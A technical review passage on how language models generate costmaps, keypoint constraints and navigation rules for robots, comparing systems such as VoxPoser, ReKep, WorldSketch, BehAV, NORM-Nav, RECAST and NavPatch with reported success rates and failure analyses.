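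The user's warning therefore penalizes going near the vase but does not forbid it. As with the drawer reward, a high enough avoidance weight (here, above 1.25) would make the robot take the long detour. Huang and colleagues fixed the weights in advance, so GPT-4 can affect this tradeoff only through the values and distances it writes into the maps.

A real prohibition would remove the cells around the vase from the search. This would protect the vase, but on a crowded table it might leave the robot with no path.

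Ling, Owalekar and colleagues (2025), in *IMPACT*, measured how much a ban on contact can hinder a robot. They had GPT-4o rate every object on a table from 0 to 10, with higher ratings for objects that should not be touched. In one scene, a wine glass got 8 and a toy bear got 3, so the planner could push the bear aside to reach a jar behind it. Ling and colleagues point out that VoxPoser relies on the user to say what the robot should avoid.

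In 20 cluttered simulated scenes, their planner succeeded in 73.75% of attempts. The same type of planner succeeded in 15.75% when it had to search for a contact-free path.

Most of this gain came from allowing the robot to touch objects. When Ling and colleagues set every object's cost to zero, the planner still succeeded 65% of the time, so GPT-4o's ratings added about nine percentage points. Even that may overstate their benefit, because the test for success also used the ratings, requiring the combined rating of all the objects the robot hit to stay below 10.

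Soft costs make sense for a toy bear, which can be bumped without damage, but a hard limit would be safer for a vase because soft costs protect it only if the weights are set well. *IMPACT* partly combines the two approaches by planning pushes for objects rated 5 or lower and adding a penalty for coming close to the others.

### Replanning without calling GPT-4 again

GPT-4 is too slow to call for every movement, so VoxPoser stores the code that GPT-4 writes for each sub-task. Five times a second, VoxPoser runs this code on the latest camera images, updates the maps and plans again.

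The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) also describes this division of labour, in which the motion planner can respond to changes in geometry without calling the language model at every step.

The stored code can follow objects as they move, but it can't change which objects it takes into account. If somebody puts a wine glass on the table halfway through, code that looks up only the handle and the vase will not add a penalty for the glass. A person would have to notice the glass and give a new instruction.

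VoxPoser accepts instructions that don't name an action. On their project page, Huang and colleagues show a robot setting a table for a user who says "I am left-handed", and the robot moves the fork from the right side of the bowl to the left. In another demonstration, the user tells a robot putting a lid on a teapot that it is off by 1 cm.

In a third demonstration, the instruction is to open a drawer exactly halfway. Without a model of the drawer, the system has no measure of how far it opens, so GPT-4's program opens it fully, records how far the handle travelled, and pushes the drawer back to the midpoint. These demonstrations come without success rates, so they show what the method can do but not how reliably.

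### Results on a real arm

Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research, with ten attempts per task in each condition. In half of the attempts, they pushed the robot, moved objects or undid its progress, for example by pulling the drawer open while the robot was closing it.

The VoxPoser paper compares its method with a version of Code as Policies in which the language model could only combine fixed primitives for moving to a position, rotating, setting the speed, and opening or closing the gripper. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

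| Task | Primitives | Primitives, disturbed | VoxPoser | VoxPoser, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to one object, avoid another | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Set the table for pasta | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Close a drawer | 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Open a vitamin bottle | 5 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Sweep paper into a dustpan | 0 | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| All tasks | 24% | 0% | 88% | 70% |

Ten attempts are too few to say much about any single task, and the gap on opening a bottle could easily be chance. The overall difference is too large to be explained by chance.

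The first task is the fairest test of the maps because the robot only has to move its gripper. The primitives can move the gripper to the first object, but they can't bend its path around the second unless the language model works out the intermediate points, which it failed to do in all ten attempts.

The results for closing the drawer and sweeping the paper are less clear. When an object has to move, VoxPoser samples random pushes, predicts where each would send the object, and carries out the best one with a ready-made pushing motion. The other system's list of primitives has no push, so some of VoxPoser's advantage on these tasks may come from this extra skill. Huang and colleagues say that their method could instead plan the push in full, which would take more computing time.

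VoxPoser checks the scene five times a second, while the other system, which scored 0% under disturbance, has no comparable planner to correct its movements. The result is good evidence for fast replanning, but a program built from primitives could also check the scene again and retry when something goes wrong.

### New instructions in simulation

A larger test used 13 simulated tasks involving coloured blocks, coloured lines and a cabinet, with 20 attempts per task for each set of attributes. Templates such as "push the [object] along the [line]" could produce 2,766 different instructions.

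This time Huang and colleagues also included a learned costmap, their own variant of Sharma and colleagues' method. They trained it on some of the instructions and attributes, such as colours and positions, and withheld others. For the two systems that use a language model, a familiar instruction is one that may appear in the prompt's examples.

| What is new | Type of task | Learned costmap | Primitives | VoxPoser |
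|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Handling objects | 21.0% | 41.0% | 64.0% |
| Nothing | Spatial constraints | 53.8% | 43.8% | 77.5% |
| Attributes | Handling objects | 3.0% | 46.0% | 60.0% |
| Attributes | Spatial constraints | 3.8% | 25.0% | 58.8% |
| Instructions and attributes | Handling objects | 0.0% | 17.5% | 65.0% |
| Instructions and attributes | Spatial constraints | 0.0% | 25.0% | 76.7% |

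On one task, moving the gripper to a named side of a block, the learned costmap succeeded in 95% of attempts with colours seen in training, compared with 90% for VoxPoser. With new colours, the learned costmap never succeeded. VoxPoser still succeeded in 55% of attempts, because GPT-4 and the pretrained vision models could already interpret a phrase like "purple block".

VoxPoser did better on entirely new instructions than on familiar ones with new attributes, which is a little surprising, though some of the new tasks may be easier. The averages for new instructions come from very few tasks. The 65.0% average covers two pushing tasks, and the 76.7% average covers three tasks with spatial constraints, one of which is also a pushing task. The results show a large gap between VoxPoser and the learned cost map, but they cover too few tasks to predict how VoxPoser would do on an arbitrary request.

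A map helps most when the instruction depends on the robot's distance from an object. To make the robot change speed within a few centimetres of a block, VoxPoser needs only one small region in the speed map. It succeeded in 100% of attempts at this task with familiar attributes and 95% with new ones, compared with 10% and 0% for the primitives. When the robot had to stay a minimum distance from a block, VoxPoser succeeded in 85% and 90% of attempts, and the primitives in 15% and 20%.

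VoxPoser had no such advantage when an instruction called for a short sequence of steps. The primitives were more successful at grasping a block at a given speed, succeeding in 75% of attempts with familiar attributes and 70% with new ones, compared with 65% and 40% for VoxPoser. The two methods were equally successful at dropping a block at a given position.

All 13 simulated tasks have a single phase, so they don't test how well GPT-4 splits up longer instructions. They also don't show whether the robot kept a safe distance when the instruction didn't specify one, as in "watch out for the vase." VoxPoser's vision errors and its difficulty with doors and other tasks that depend on contact are separate problems.

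### Cost maps as a check on learned policies

Later work has used similar maps to correct robots that learned their movements from demonstrations. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions without a separate planner. Such a model can fall back on movements from its training data, so if somebody moves a carrot, the gripper may still go to where the carrot used to be.

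Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Affordance Field Intervention*, built a 3D cost field to catch this. Its formula closely resembles VoxPoser's combination of maps:

V = w_target · V_target + w_obst · V_obst

Both terms are costs here, so V_target grows with distance from the target and V_obst grows near obstacles. GPT-4o splits the instruction into stages and names the current target, and a fixed program computes the field. The language model therefore does less than in VoxPoser, where it also writes the code for the map.

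When the gripper has almost stopped but is still far from the target, the system moves it back to the recent position with the lowest cost and picks several low-cost points nearby. At each point, the action model proposes a few movements, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest total cost. The cost field leaves a gap around the target so that the obstacle term doesn't penalize the robot for touching the object it has to grasp.

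Xu and colleagues tested four tasks on a real arm, with changes in object position, colour, type and background. They report an average gain of 23.5 percentage points across two action models. For one model, moving the carrot had reduced successes to 6 out of 20 attempts, and the cost field raised them to 13.

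## Where do VoxPoser's maps fail, and do keypoint constraints help?

Huang and colleagues sorted VoxPoser's failures by the step that went wrong. A perception error is a missed or misplaced object, a specification error is a wrong value in the map, and a dynamics error is a wrong prediction of how an object will move. They did this in simulation, where they knew every object's exact position and how it would respond.

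VoxPoser made fewer specification errors than the two systems it was compared with, the learned costmap and the programs built from ready-made primitives. The comparison is a little unfair to the learned costmap, which uses a single network to turn an image into costs, so all of its vision mistakes counted as specification errors. The comparison with the primitives is fairer because a language model chose the values there too.

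On the real arm, most errors came from perception. The object detector was sensitive to how an object lay at the start and less reliable with parts of objects, such as handles. Its mistakes cause errors in the movement. If the detector places a drawer handle 5 cm too far left, the map's highest value is also 5 cm too far left, and the planner steers the gripper there.

VoxPoser can also fail to grasp an object it has found. In a rerun of VoxPoser for *ReSemAct* (2025), the robot did well when the centre of an object was a good place to grip it, as with a napkin, and much worse when it wasn't. Failed grasps were also common in *VLABench* (2024), a simulated benchmark, partly because the language model had too little information to decide how to turn the gripper.

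### Doors, windows and fridges

VoxPoser's planner has almost no model of contact. When the map guides the gripper, the planner assumes everything else stays still. When the map guides an object, the planner assumes a push moves the object the same distance and in the same direction as the push. That is good enough for sweeping paper, but not for opening a door, which swings on a hinge and may not move until the handle goes down.

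Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on simulated doors, windows and fridges, where its plans almost always failed. They therefore had the robot learn a dynamics model, a small neural network that predicts what the robot will observe after an action. The robot alternated between trying actions and retraining the network on the results.

Most random actions never touch the handle, so the network learns little about the door from them. The robot instead started from VoxPoser's failed plans and added small random changes to each point along the path. The table shows the average over three runs.

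| Task | VoxPoser's plan alone | Learning without the plan | Learning with the plan | Learning time with the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | 6.7% | 58.3% | 88.3% | 142 seconds |
| Window | 3.3% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 137 seconds |
| Fridge | 18.3% | 70.0% | 91.7% | 71 seconds |

Learning without the plan reached a 12-hour limit on all three tasks and still had lower success rates. VoxPoser's plans therefore seem to have been roughly right about where to go and in what order, but wrong about the details of contact. The experiment doesn't show that a model learned on one door works on another, and Huang and colleagues say VoxPoser still needs a general model of contact.

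### What a map cannot express

Some of VoxPoser's problems come from its planner, so better vision and a better model of contact would not fix them. The planner finds a path only for the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit a vase that the gripper avoids. Its greedy search can also get stuck. Planning for the whole arm and using a stronger search could fix both problems without changing the maps.

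A harder limit is that each value in the map scores the position of a single point. This works for "stay 10 cm above the cup", even if the cup moves, because VoxPoser keeps redrawing the map. But "keep the teapot level" depends on how high the spout is compared with the handle, which a score for one point can't capture. The rotation map can set the gripper's angle, but the language model would have to work out which angle keeps the pot level, and that depends on how the gripper is holding it.

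### Constraints between keypoints

*ReKep* (Huang, Wang et al., 2024) replaces VoxPoser's maps with relations between numbered points on the objects. Wenlong Huang led the work on both.

To find candidate keypoints, the system first uses Segment Anything to outline the objects in a camera image. DINOv2, another pretrained vision model, computes features that tend to differ between parts of an object. The system groups each object's pixels into five clusters by these features, takes the centre of each cluster as a candidate, and drops candidates within 8 cm of another one.

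GPT-4o then receives the instruction and the image with the numbered points drawn on it. It splits the task into stages and writes constraints for each stage as Python functions. Each function returns a cost, and the constraint holds when the cost is zero or less. A sub-goal constraint must hold at the end of the stage, and a path constraint throughout it.

Pouring tea has three stages. The robot grasps the handle, moves the spout over the cup while keeping the teapot upright, and then tilts the pot while the spout stays above the cup. In simplified form, with illustrative numbers, the constraints for the second stage could look like this:

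```python
# points: 0 = handle, 1 = spout, 2 = cup opening
def subgoal(gripper, points):
    target = points[2] + [0, 0, 0.10]              # 10 cm above the cup
    return distance(points[1], target) - 0.01      # within 1 cm

def path(gripper, points):
    return abs(points[1].z - points[0].z) - 0.02   # level within 2 cm
```

Suppose the handle and spout are 15 cm apart and start at the same height. If the pot tips forward by 30 degrees, the spout drops 7.5 cm below the handle. The path function then returns 0.075 − 0.02 = 0.055, which violates the constraint because it is above zero. The constraint allows the pot to tilt up to about 8 degrees. GPT-4o doesn't have to calculate the gripper's angle, because the solver finds one that satisfies the function.

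This example also leaves the pot free to roll sideways around the line from handle to spout, which could spill the tea without changing the height of either point. Preventing this requires a constraint on a third point that is not on that line. ReKep allows such constraints, but the language model has to generate them.

The solver first looks for a gripper position and angle that meet the sub-goal constraints, then for a path that gets there without breaking the path constraints. It assumes the points on a held object move rigidly with the gripper and all other points stay still for the next tenth of a second. Cost terms penalize collisions, long paths and positions the arm can't reach. The first solution takes about a second, and the solver then updates it about ten times a second as the cameras track the points.

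The software multiplies any constraint violation by a large weight and adds it to the total cost, much as VoxPoser adds a penalty near the vase. The solver can therefore still break a constraint if every alternative has a higher total cost.

ReKep can also go back to an earlier stage. If someone moves the cup while the robot is pouring, the robot levels the teapot and lines it up again. If someone takes the teapot away, the robot returns to the grasping stage.

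### How well did ReKep work?

Huang and colleagues tested ReKep on seven tasks with physical robots, ten attempts each. They gave VoxPoser the same language model and camera images. In the last column, people chose the keypoints and wrote the constraints.

| Task | VoxPoser | ReKep | ReKep with human-written constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour tea | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Recycle a can | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0 | 3 | 6 |
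| Tape a box | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Fold a sweater (two arms) | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Pack shoes (two arms) | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fold a blanket with a person (two arms) | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| All tasks | 10.0% | 44.3% | 68.6% |

VoxPoser's 10% success rate on ReKep's tasks is far below the 88% it reached on its own five. The new tasks are harder, and Huang and colleagues chose them to test abilities that ReKep adds, such as coordinating two arms. The comparison shows that relations between points help with this kind of task, but it doesn't show that ReKep is better at simpler ones, such as closing a drawer.

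The difference between the last two columns, about 24 percentage points, comes from badly chosen keypoints and badly written constraints. Sometimes the system proposed no point where the task needed one, and sometimes GPT-4o referred to the wrong point.

Even with human-written constraints, almost a third of ReKep's attempts failed. The largest source of error was the software that tracks the keypoints, which often lost them when something blocked the camera's view. The solver caused few failures. When people moved objects during three of the tasks, ReKep succeeded in 26.7% of attempts, or 46.7% with human-written constraints, compared with 6.7% for VoxPoser.

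The automatic system could not produce all the keypoints and constraints needed for longer tasks, such as preparing a breakfast tray in ten stages. Huang and colleagues wrote them by hand for that task. They located the keypoints only at the start of each stage because the tracker couldn't follow them all.

ReKep also left out hinged and sliding objects, which it judged to require better spatial reasoning than the vision-language models of the time had. It therefore did not solve VoxPoser's problem with doors.

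### Reruns on other robots

Several groups have since used ReKep as a baseline for their own systems. They had little reason to tune it, so its scores may be somewhat low, but they give similar reasons for its failures.

*ZeroDex* (Kim, Baik and colleagues, 2026) tested ReKep on a real arm with a five-fingered hand, using ReKep's released code to choose keypoints and write constraints. Every method used the same software for grasping and movement, so the test mostly compares how well each one locates things. ReKep succeeded in 11 of 20 attempts. Seven of its nine failures came from locating the wrong place, and the other two from the solver.

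ReKep fails partly because it gets the 3D position of a new keypoint from a single camera view. At the rim of a basket, an error of a few pixels can put the point on the table behind it. ZeroDex uses a vision-language model to find the same point in four camera views, calculates a 3D position from each pair of views and keeps the position that agrees with the most views. It succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, and none of its three failures came from locating the wrong place.

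In a test for *O³Afford* (2025), ReKep succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts across five real tasks. *ManiAgent* (2025) reports that ReKep handled simple pick-and-place well but failed at stacking, because it could not set a target directly above the lower block. When objects were close together, ReKep's keypoints often missed the object it was supposed to grasp.

The way ReKep chooses keypoints may explain some of these misses. *Robotic Manipulation by Imitating Generated Videos Without Physical Demonstrations* (2025) attributes most of ReKep's failures to inaccurate keypoints and shows a lid with no point on its handle. In *ReSemAct*'s tests, ReKep tended to lose important points on small objects and to produce redundant constraints on large ones. ReKep drops candidate points within 8 cm of each other, which would remove important points on small objects because many handles and knobs are closer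 than that to the rest of the object.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Intermediate Representation for VLM-based Robot Manipulation*, blame the code as well. To cut a carrot, ReKep's language model has to build the direction of the blade and of the carrot out of individual points and then write the geometry that relates them. Tang and colleagues give the model a short list of functions to combine instead:

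```python
perpendicular_cost(get_axis("carrot"), get_axis("knife blade"))
```

On eight real tasks, the system's average success rate was 15% higher than that of OmniManip, another recent system, and it also did better than VoxPoser and ReKep. Some of the gain may come from a new method for finding object parts, which compares the image with labelled examples. The design partly returns to the ready-made terms used in Language to Rewards.

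### Can a newer language model rescue ReKep?

GPT-4o wrote ReKep's original constraints. *WorldSketch* (Wang, 2026) tested ReKep with a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, on 30 simulated kitchen tasks, with three attempts at each. ReKep succeeded in only 5 of the 90 attempts.

Wang traced 78% of the failures to wrong keypoints or constraints. The simulator tracked the points perfectly, so tracking errors did not cause any failures. In 34 attempts, the language model told the robot to grasp a point on the wrong part. In 33 of those, the image included a point on the right part, so proposing better keypoints would not have fixed the mistake. In one failed attempt, the robot tried to grasp a point on a rolling pin inside a drawer.

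The test was also hard for ReKep. Five of the six task groups involve moving doors, drawers, knobs, buttons or levers, which ReKep's designers had mostly avoided, and the robot's base had to stay in one place. ReKep's simulation code normally attaches an object to the gripper once the robot grasps it. Wang instead required the gripper to hold the object physically, and only 13 of 2,593 grasps held. The robot kept returning to an earlier stage and trying again, so an attempt took at least 97 minutes on average. Still, Wang judged that most of the programs would have failed even with a firm grip.

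Keypoint constraints did better in a second experiment, in which Wang combined them with GPT-6 Astra and better software for movement. This version succeeded in 16 of 26 attempts at more common kitchen tasks. Both the language model and the tasks were different, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. But the result suggests that ReKep's score of 5 out of 90 was due more to its particular system than to a basic flaw in describing tasks as relations between points.

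### Modelling the door instead of the movement

Wang's own system, WorldSketch, has the language model describe how the object works. To open a cabinet, the model marks the corners of the door and the ends of its handle, and identifies the hinged edge. Depth cameras supply the measurements. The system draws the result over the camera image so that the model can correct it. A planner then finds a grasp and a movement that follows the door's arc.

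Some mechanisms are impossible to identify from a picture, such as which way a tap turns on. WorldSketch therefore keeps several hypotheses and updates their probabilities after each attempt. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that a lever turns left and a 20% chance that it turns right. The robot pushes left and the lever resists. In Wang's settings, resistance has a probability of 0.04 if the direction was correct and 0.60 if it was the reverse. The new probability that the lever turns right is

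0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.04) = 0.79

so the robot tries right next.

WorldSketch succeeded in 82 of the 90 kitchen attempts. VoxPoser's untrained plans almost always failed on this type of task. With WorldSketch, the robot needed no practice to learn a dynamics model, because the hinge and the door's measurements are enough to predict the door's path.

The success rate would probably be lower than 91% in a real kitchen. Wang designed many of the system's ways of touching things for this simulator's appliances, and the simulated cameras measured depth exactly. In a test of an earlier version, adding depth errors of about 1 cm cut successes from 16 to 9 on the same 23 tasks. With errors of about 2 cm, successes fell from 20 to 4 out of 30.

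### How do these systems compare with learned policies?

Wang also ran two vision-language-action models on the same 90 kitchen attempts, using versions trained on demonstrations of these tasks.

| System | Trained on these tasks | Successes out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| ReKep | No | 5 |
| Code as Policies | No | 8 |
| CaP-Agent0, which revises its code after seeing the result | No | 30 |
| π0.5 | Yes | 35 |
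| GR00T N1.5 (average of three runs) | Yes | 40 |
| WorldSketch | No | 82 |

The learned policies did much better than ReKep here. They also took about a minute per attempt, compared with seven minutes for WorldSketch. GR00T often reached the goal and then undid it. It would have scored between 52 and 59 if reaching the goal at any point had counted.

The comparison changes when the situation differs from the training data. Huang and colleagues trained a smaller policy, without a pretrained language model, on 100 demonstrations of pouring tea in simulation. They tested it and ReKep 100 times in each of three conditions.

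| System | Familiar positions | New positions | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 93% | 31% | 14% |
| ReKep | 75% | 68% | 72% |

The learned policy did better on what it was trained on, but its success rate fell sharply with a new teapot or cup. ReKep's success rate barely changed, since it locates a handle and a spout each time. This comparison covers only one task and a small policy, and the drop should be smaller for a model trained on far more data.

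Demonstrations may also fall short on new hardware. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, GR00T and Being-H0, on 100 demonstrations of throwing away a piece of rubbish with their robot hand. GR00T succeeded in 30% of attempts and Being-H0 in none, while ZeroDex succeeded in 95% without any demonstrations of the task. Both fine-tuned models nearly always reached the object but seldom got a stable grip on it. The test did not include ReKep, and ZeroDex gets its grasps from separate software that checks each one in a physics simulator, so the result supports combining keypoints with that software more than it supports keypoints alone.

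## How are language-generated costmaps used in navigation, and when do they misfire?

VoxPoser fills new grids for each instruction. A mobile robot, however, normally already has a costmap, a grid that assigns each cell a penalty for crossing it, because its planner needs one to find the route around obstacles with the lowest total penalty. A language model can add rules to that map without changing the planner.

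Older navigation software kept most of its information in a single grid. Lu, Hershberger and Smart (2014) separated this information into layers in *Layered costmaps for context-sensitive navigation*. One layer can hold the walls from a stored map, another the obstacles that a laser scanner currently detects, and a third a rule such as "keep off the grass". The software combines the layers into one grid for the planner, and changing the rule affects only its own layer.

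In ROS, a widely used set of open-source robot software, costmap cells hold 0 for free ground, 254 for an obstacle and 255 for unknown ground. A value of 253 means the robot would hit an obstacle if its centre were in that cell. An inflation layer raises the cost around obstacles so that the robot keeps its distance.

*Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026) combines layers by keeping the highest value in each cell, so a low cost in the rule layer can't erase an obstacle. However, a rule can also lose its effect. If grass has a cost of 60 and a nearby wall already raises a cell to 100, the cell stays at 100 whether or not it is grass.

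### High costs and forbidden cells

A rule can forbid the robot from entering an area or only discourage it. *Navigating with Keepout Zones*, a tutorial for Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, describes both. The robot never enters a forbidden cell. It may enter an "undesirable" one, but the higher the cell's cost, the sooner the planner tries to get it out.

Suppose each cell is 1 m wide and costs 1 on pavement and 5 on grass. The direct route to the goal crosses six cells of pavement and four of grass, so it costs 6 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 26. A robot that minimizes total cost will therefore take a detour along the pavement if it is shorter than 26 m.

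| Pavement detour | Grass has a high cost | Grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cells | Takes the detour | Takes the detour |
| 40 cells | Crosses the grass | Takes the detour |
| Blocked | Crosses the grass | Finds no path |

If grass cost 10 per cell, the direct route would cost 46 and the robot would take the 40-cell detour. But it would still cross the grass to avoid a 50-cell detour, and if the pavement were blocked, it would cross the grass at any finite cost. VoxPoser's penalty around the vase has the same weakness.

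Forbidding a cell makes sense for a staircase or a closed loading bay. For grass, the user might prefer that the robot briefly cross the lawn if it can't otherwise reach its destination. The instruction "keep off the grass" doesn't settle this, so the language model or the system's designer has to decide whether to forbid those cells.

### Earlier systems

*Visual Language Maps for Robot Navigation* (Huang, Mees and colleagues, 2022) introduced maps that a robot can search by object name. Different robots could share one map, and each could derive its own obstacle map from a list of things to avoid.

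Weerakoon, Elnoor and colleagues (2024), in *BehAV*, turned spoken-style rules into costs. GPT-4 splits each rule into an action, such as "stay away from", and an object, such as "grass", and rates the action. CLIPSeg, a small vision model, estimates how likely each pixel in the camera image is to show the object. The cost is this probability multiplied by how undesirable the action is. A pixel that is 90% likely to be grass, with an action rated 0.8, gets a cost of 0.72. (The published formula multiplies by desirability, which would make pavement costly and stop signs cheap. The text also describes the same number as undesirability, and only that reading fits the rest of the system.)

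BehAV, tested on a four-legged Vision 60 robot, succeeded in 70% to 90% of trials in each of five outdoor settings, with at least ten trials per setting. The best competing system in each setting succeeded in 10% to 70% of trials. Success required following rules, such as stopping for a hand gesture. Several competing systems had no way to accept such rules, so part of the gap reflects differences in what the systems were built to do.

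Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Language as Cost*, had the model look for hazards without waiting for an instruction. GPT-4o lists things in the camera image that could become dangerous, such as a closed door that someone might open. A smaller model gives each one an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. The cost at distance d from the hazard is

cost = (score / 3) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the cost spreads. A score of 3 gives a cost of 1 at the hazard itself, the same as a solid obstacle, while a score of 2 gives 0.67. The highest score therefore forbids a cell, and lower scores only discourage the robot from entering it.

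Oh and colleagues tested Language as Cost on a simulated quadruped, with ten runs in each of three scenes. With an ordinary obstacle map, the robot failed every time a door swung open or a seated person pushed back a chair. With Language as Cost, it succeeded every time. E2Map, which raises costs after a collision, succeeded in nine runs out of ten in each scene, so the advantage of Language as Cost over E2Map was mostly in avoiding the first collision. The hazards in these tests did materialize, so the results don't show how much time a robot would lose to false alarms. The researchers also built maps from real camera recordings but didn't use them to navigate a physical robot.

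### NORM-Nav: terrain, side and speed

*NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate each instruction into an object, a side to pass on, a speed, and whether the robot may cross the object. The model can leave the last three blank. Vision software finds the object in the camera image, laser measurements give its position, and the system draws a rectangle around it on the map.

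The terrain layer opens or forbids the whole rectangle. A curtain looks like a wall to a laser scanner, but the instruction "go through the curtain" resets its cells to ordinary ground. In the side layer, the cost is lowest on the requested side of the rectangle and rises toward the opposite side. The speed layer sets the robot's speed limit in each cell and doesn't affect the route.

Huo and colleagues tested NORM-Nav on a simulated four-wheeled robot. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached the goal and followed every instruction. They compared NORM-Nav with BehAV, InstructNav (a landmark-based system), and INF (an earlier system for obstacles that a robot can push through).

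| Task | BehAV | InstructNav | INF | NORM-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a region | 60% | 50% | – | 90% |
| Avoid a region | 60% | 40% | – | 90% |
| Cross a passable obstacle | 0% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| All of these together | 30% | 20% | – | 90% |

All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each task may have been attempted as few as ten times. A physical SCOUT 2.0 wheeled robot also passed through a curtain and kept to the right of a road, but these were demonstrations without success rates.

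### RECAST: scoring the whole scene

Cho, Park and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, ask a VLM to name the surfaces in view and score each from 0 to 1 on how suitable it is for walking. The VLM also identifies risky objects, rates possible headings and points out gaps the robot can fit through. CLIPSeg then locates the surfaces, and an object detector locates the obstacles. In the resulting map, higher values are better, so it is a costmap with the sign reversed.

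RECAST multiplies the terrain score by the direction score, so pavement with a score of 0.9 in a direction rated 0.5 gets 0.45, before adjustments for obstacles and gaps. In the main versions, a trained network proposes ten short paths and the robot follows the one that scores best on the map. If every path has a stretch that scores too low, the robot stops.

In one demonstration, which closely matches the grass example, a person was blocking the pavement at night. The robot chose a path across the grass when the instruction allowed it to step there if necessary. When the instruction was never to step onto the grass, the robot rejected every path and stopped.

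In 85 simulated episodes with a Spot quadruped, RECAST's best version succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 66.7% for NavDP, the strongest baseline. On a physical Vision 60, RECAST succeeded in 27 of 35 runs across seven campus scenes, while NoMaD, the best baseline there, succeeded in 16. The physical comparison may overstate RECAST's advantage because it appears to include only the version of NavDP that isn't given the goal's location. In simulation, adding that information raised NavDP's success rate from 21.8% to 66.7%.

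RECAST also had a collision in 10 of the 35 physical runs, counting any pass within 20 cm of a person, so at least two of the 27 successful runs included a collision. Its collision rate was the lowest of any method tested, but it is still high for a robot that walks among people.

### NavPatch: correcting single objects

Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *NAVPATCH*, keep the ordinary obstacle map and have a VLM correct it one object at a time. The VLM chooses among three corrections:

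- ADD marks an obstacle that the sensors may miss, such as a cable on the floor.
- REMOVE clears something the robot can pass through, such as a curtain.
- EXTEND forbids the ground around an object, such as a traffic cone, by up to 1.5 m.

Sun and colleagues tested NavPatch on a physical wheeled robot, the Ranger Mini V3, ten times in each of five layouts. The robot succeeded in 43 of 50 runs. It succeeded in 29 of 30 runs in the three layouts where one type of correction mattered most, but in only 14 of 20 in the two layouts that mixed all three types. The only baselines were simpler versions of NavPatch, so the test doesn't show how often the robot would have succeeded with an uncorrected map.

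### A form for Nav2

Chae and colleagues give the language model much less freedom. It fills in a structured file with destinations, zones to visit or avoid, zone costs, distances to keep from people, and how long each rule lasts. The researchers call this file a policy, but it is a list of rules and does not control the robot's movements. People have already marked the zones and destinations on the map, so the model refers to them by name and doesn't have to define the zones' shapes.

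A zone can have a cost from 0 to 252, or a value of 254 if it is forbidden. Before the file takes effect, ordinary software checks it for invalid values and conflicts. If the software finds any, it rejects the whole file and keeps the previous mission.

Chae and colleagues tested four small language models and a keyword-based program on 150 written commands.

| Method | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
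|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 |

The researchers developed the commands, the prompt and the correct answers themselves, so other people's wording might cause more errors.

The navigation tests used correct rule files, with ten runs per condition in a simulated warehouse and with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, in a physical maze. On the three tasks that compared the same navigation software with and without the rules, the rules cut average travel time by 18% to 25% in simulation and 23% to 35% in the maze. For example, the physical robot took 40 seconds instead of 62 when it had advance information that a corridor was blocked. The extra information was useful, but tests with correct rule files don't measure how often a spoken or typed instruction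 would lead to a correct journey.

### Wrong and missing labels

RECAST's map leaves out anything its vision models miss, which Cho and colleagues call its main limitation. BehAV has similar trouble in poor light. Neither paper tests a remedy.

Sun and colleagues found that 40.7% of the corrections that reached the map in NavPatch had the wrong action or position. The robot never made the right correction for 42 of the 169 visible objects that needed one. In many of these cases the VLM had chosen the right object and action, but the object detector couldn't find the object reliably. Many errors were away from the robot's route, which helps explain why it still succeeded in 86% of runs.

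To address this, the system waits for good evidence from more than one camera frame before changing the map. It gives each observation a quality score, the product of three fractions that measure how much of the object is away from the edge of the image, whether enough 3D points support it, and how tightly those points cluster. The system discards scores below 0.4, adds up the rest over 1.5 seconds, and changes the map once the total reaches 1. A single score is always below 1, so one observation is never enough, but two observations with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 would be.

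| Update method | Successful runs | Wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Every observation | 35 of 50 | 68.4% |
| Quality check only | 33 of 50 | 64.6% |
| Repeated evidence only | 27 of 50 | 54.1% |
| Both | 43 of 50 | 40.7% |

Relying on repeated evidence without a quality check led to the fewest successes, perhaps because wrong corrections stayed in the map and right ones were added too late. The full method had 43 successes, compared with 35 for updating with every observation, but this difference could be due to chance.

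In the Nav2 interface, the most worrying errors are omissions. Of the 40 wrong files that the software accepted from the four language models, six left out a forbidden zone or a request to avoid people. The checking software can't detect these omissions, because the file is valid without the missing rule. Chae and colleagues suggest showing the operator the instruction next to the proposed rules, but they haven't tested this.

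### The wrong object or the wrong side

In Huo and colleagues' tests, when the instruction specified a side, BehAV and InstructNav strayed far from the path a human driver took. NORM-Nav's side layer addresses this. A steeper rise in cost made the robot follow the instruction more strictly, while a gentler rise left more room around obstacles.

The layer could still favour the wrong ground when a road runs diagonally. Its rectangles line up with the map's axes, so a rectangle around such a road also covers ground beside it, and the side of the rectangle with the lowest cost may be partly off the road. The paper reports no test of this case.

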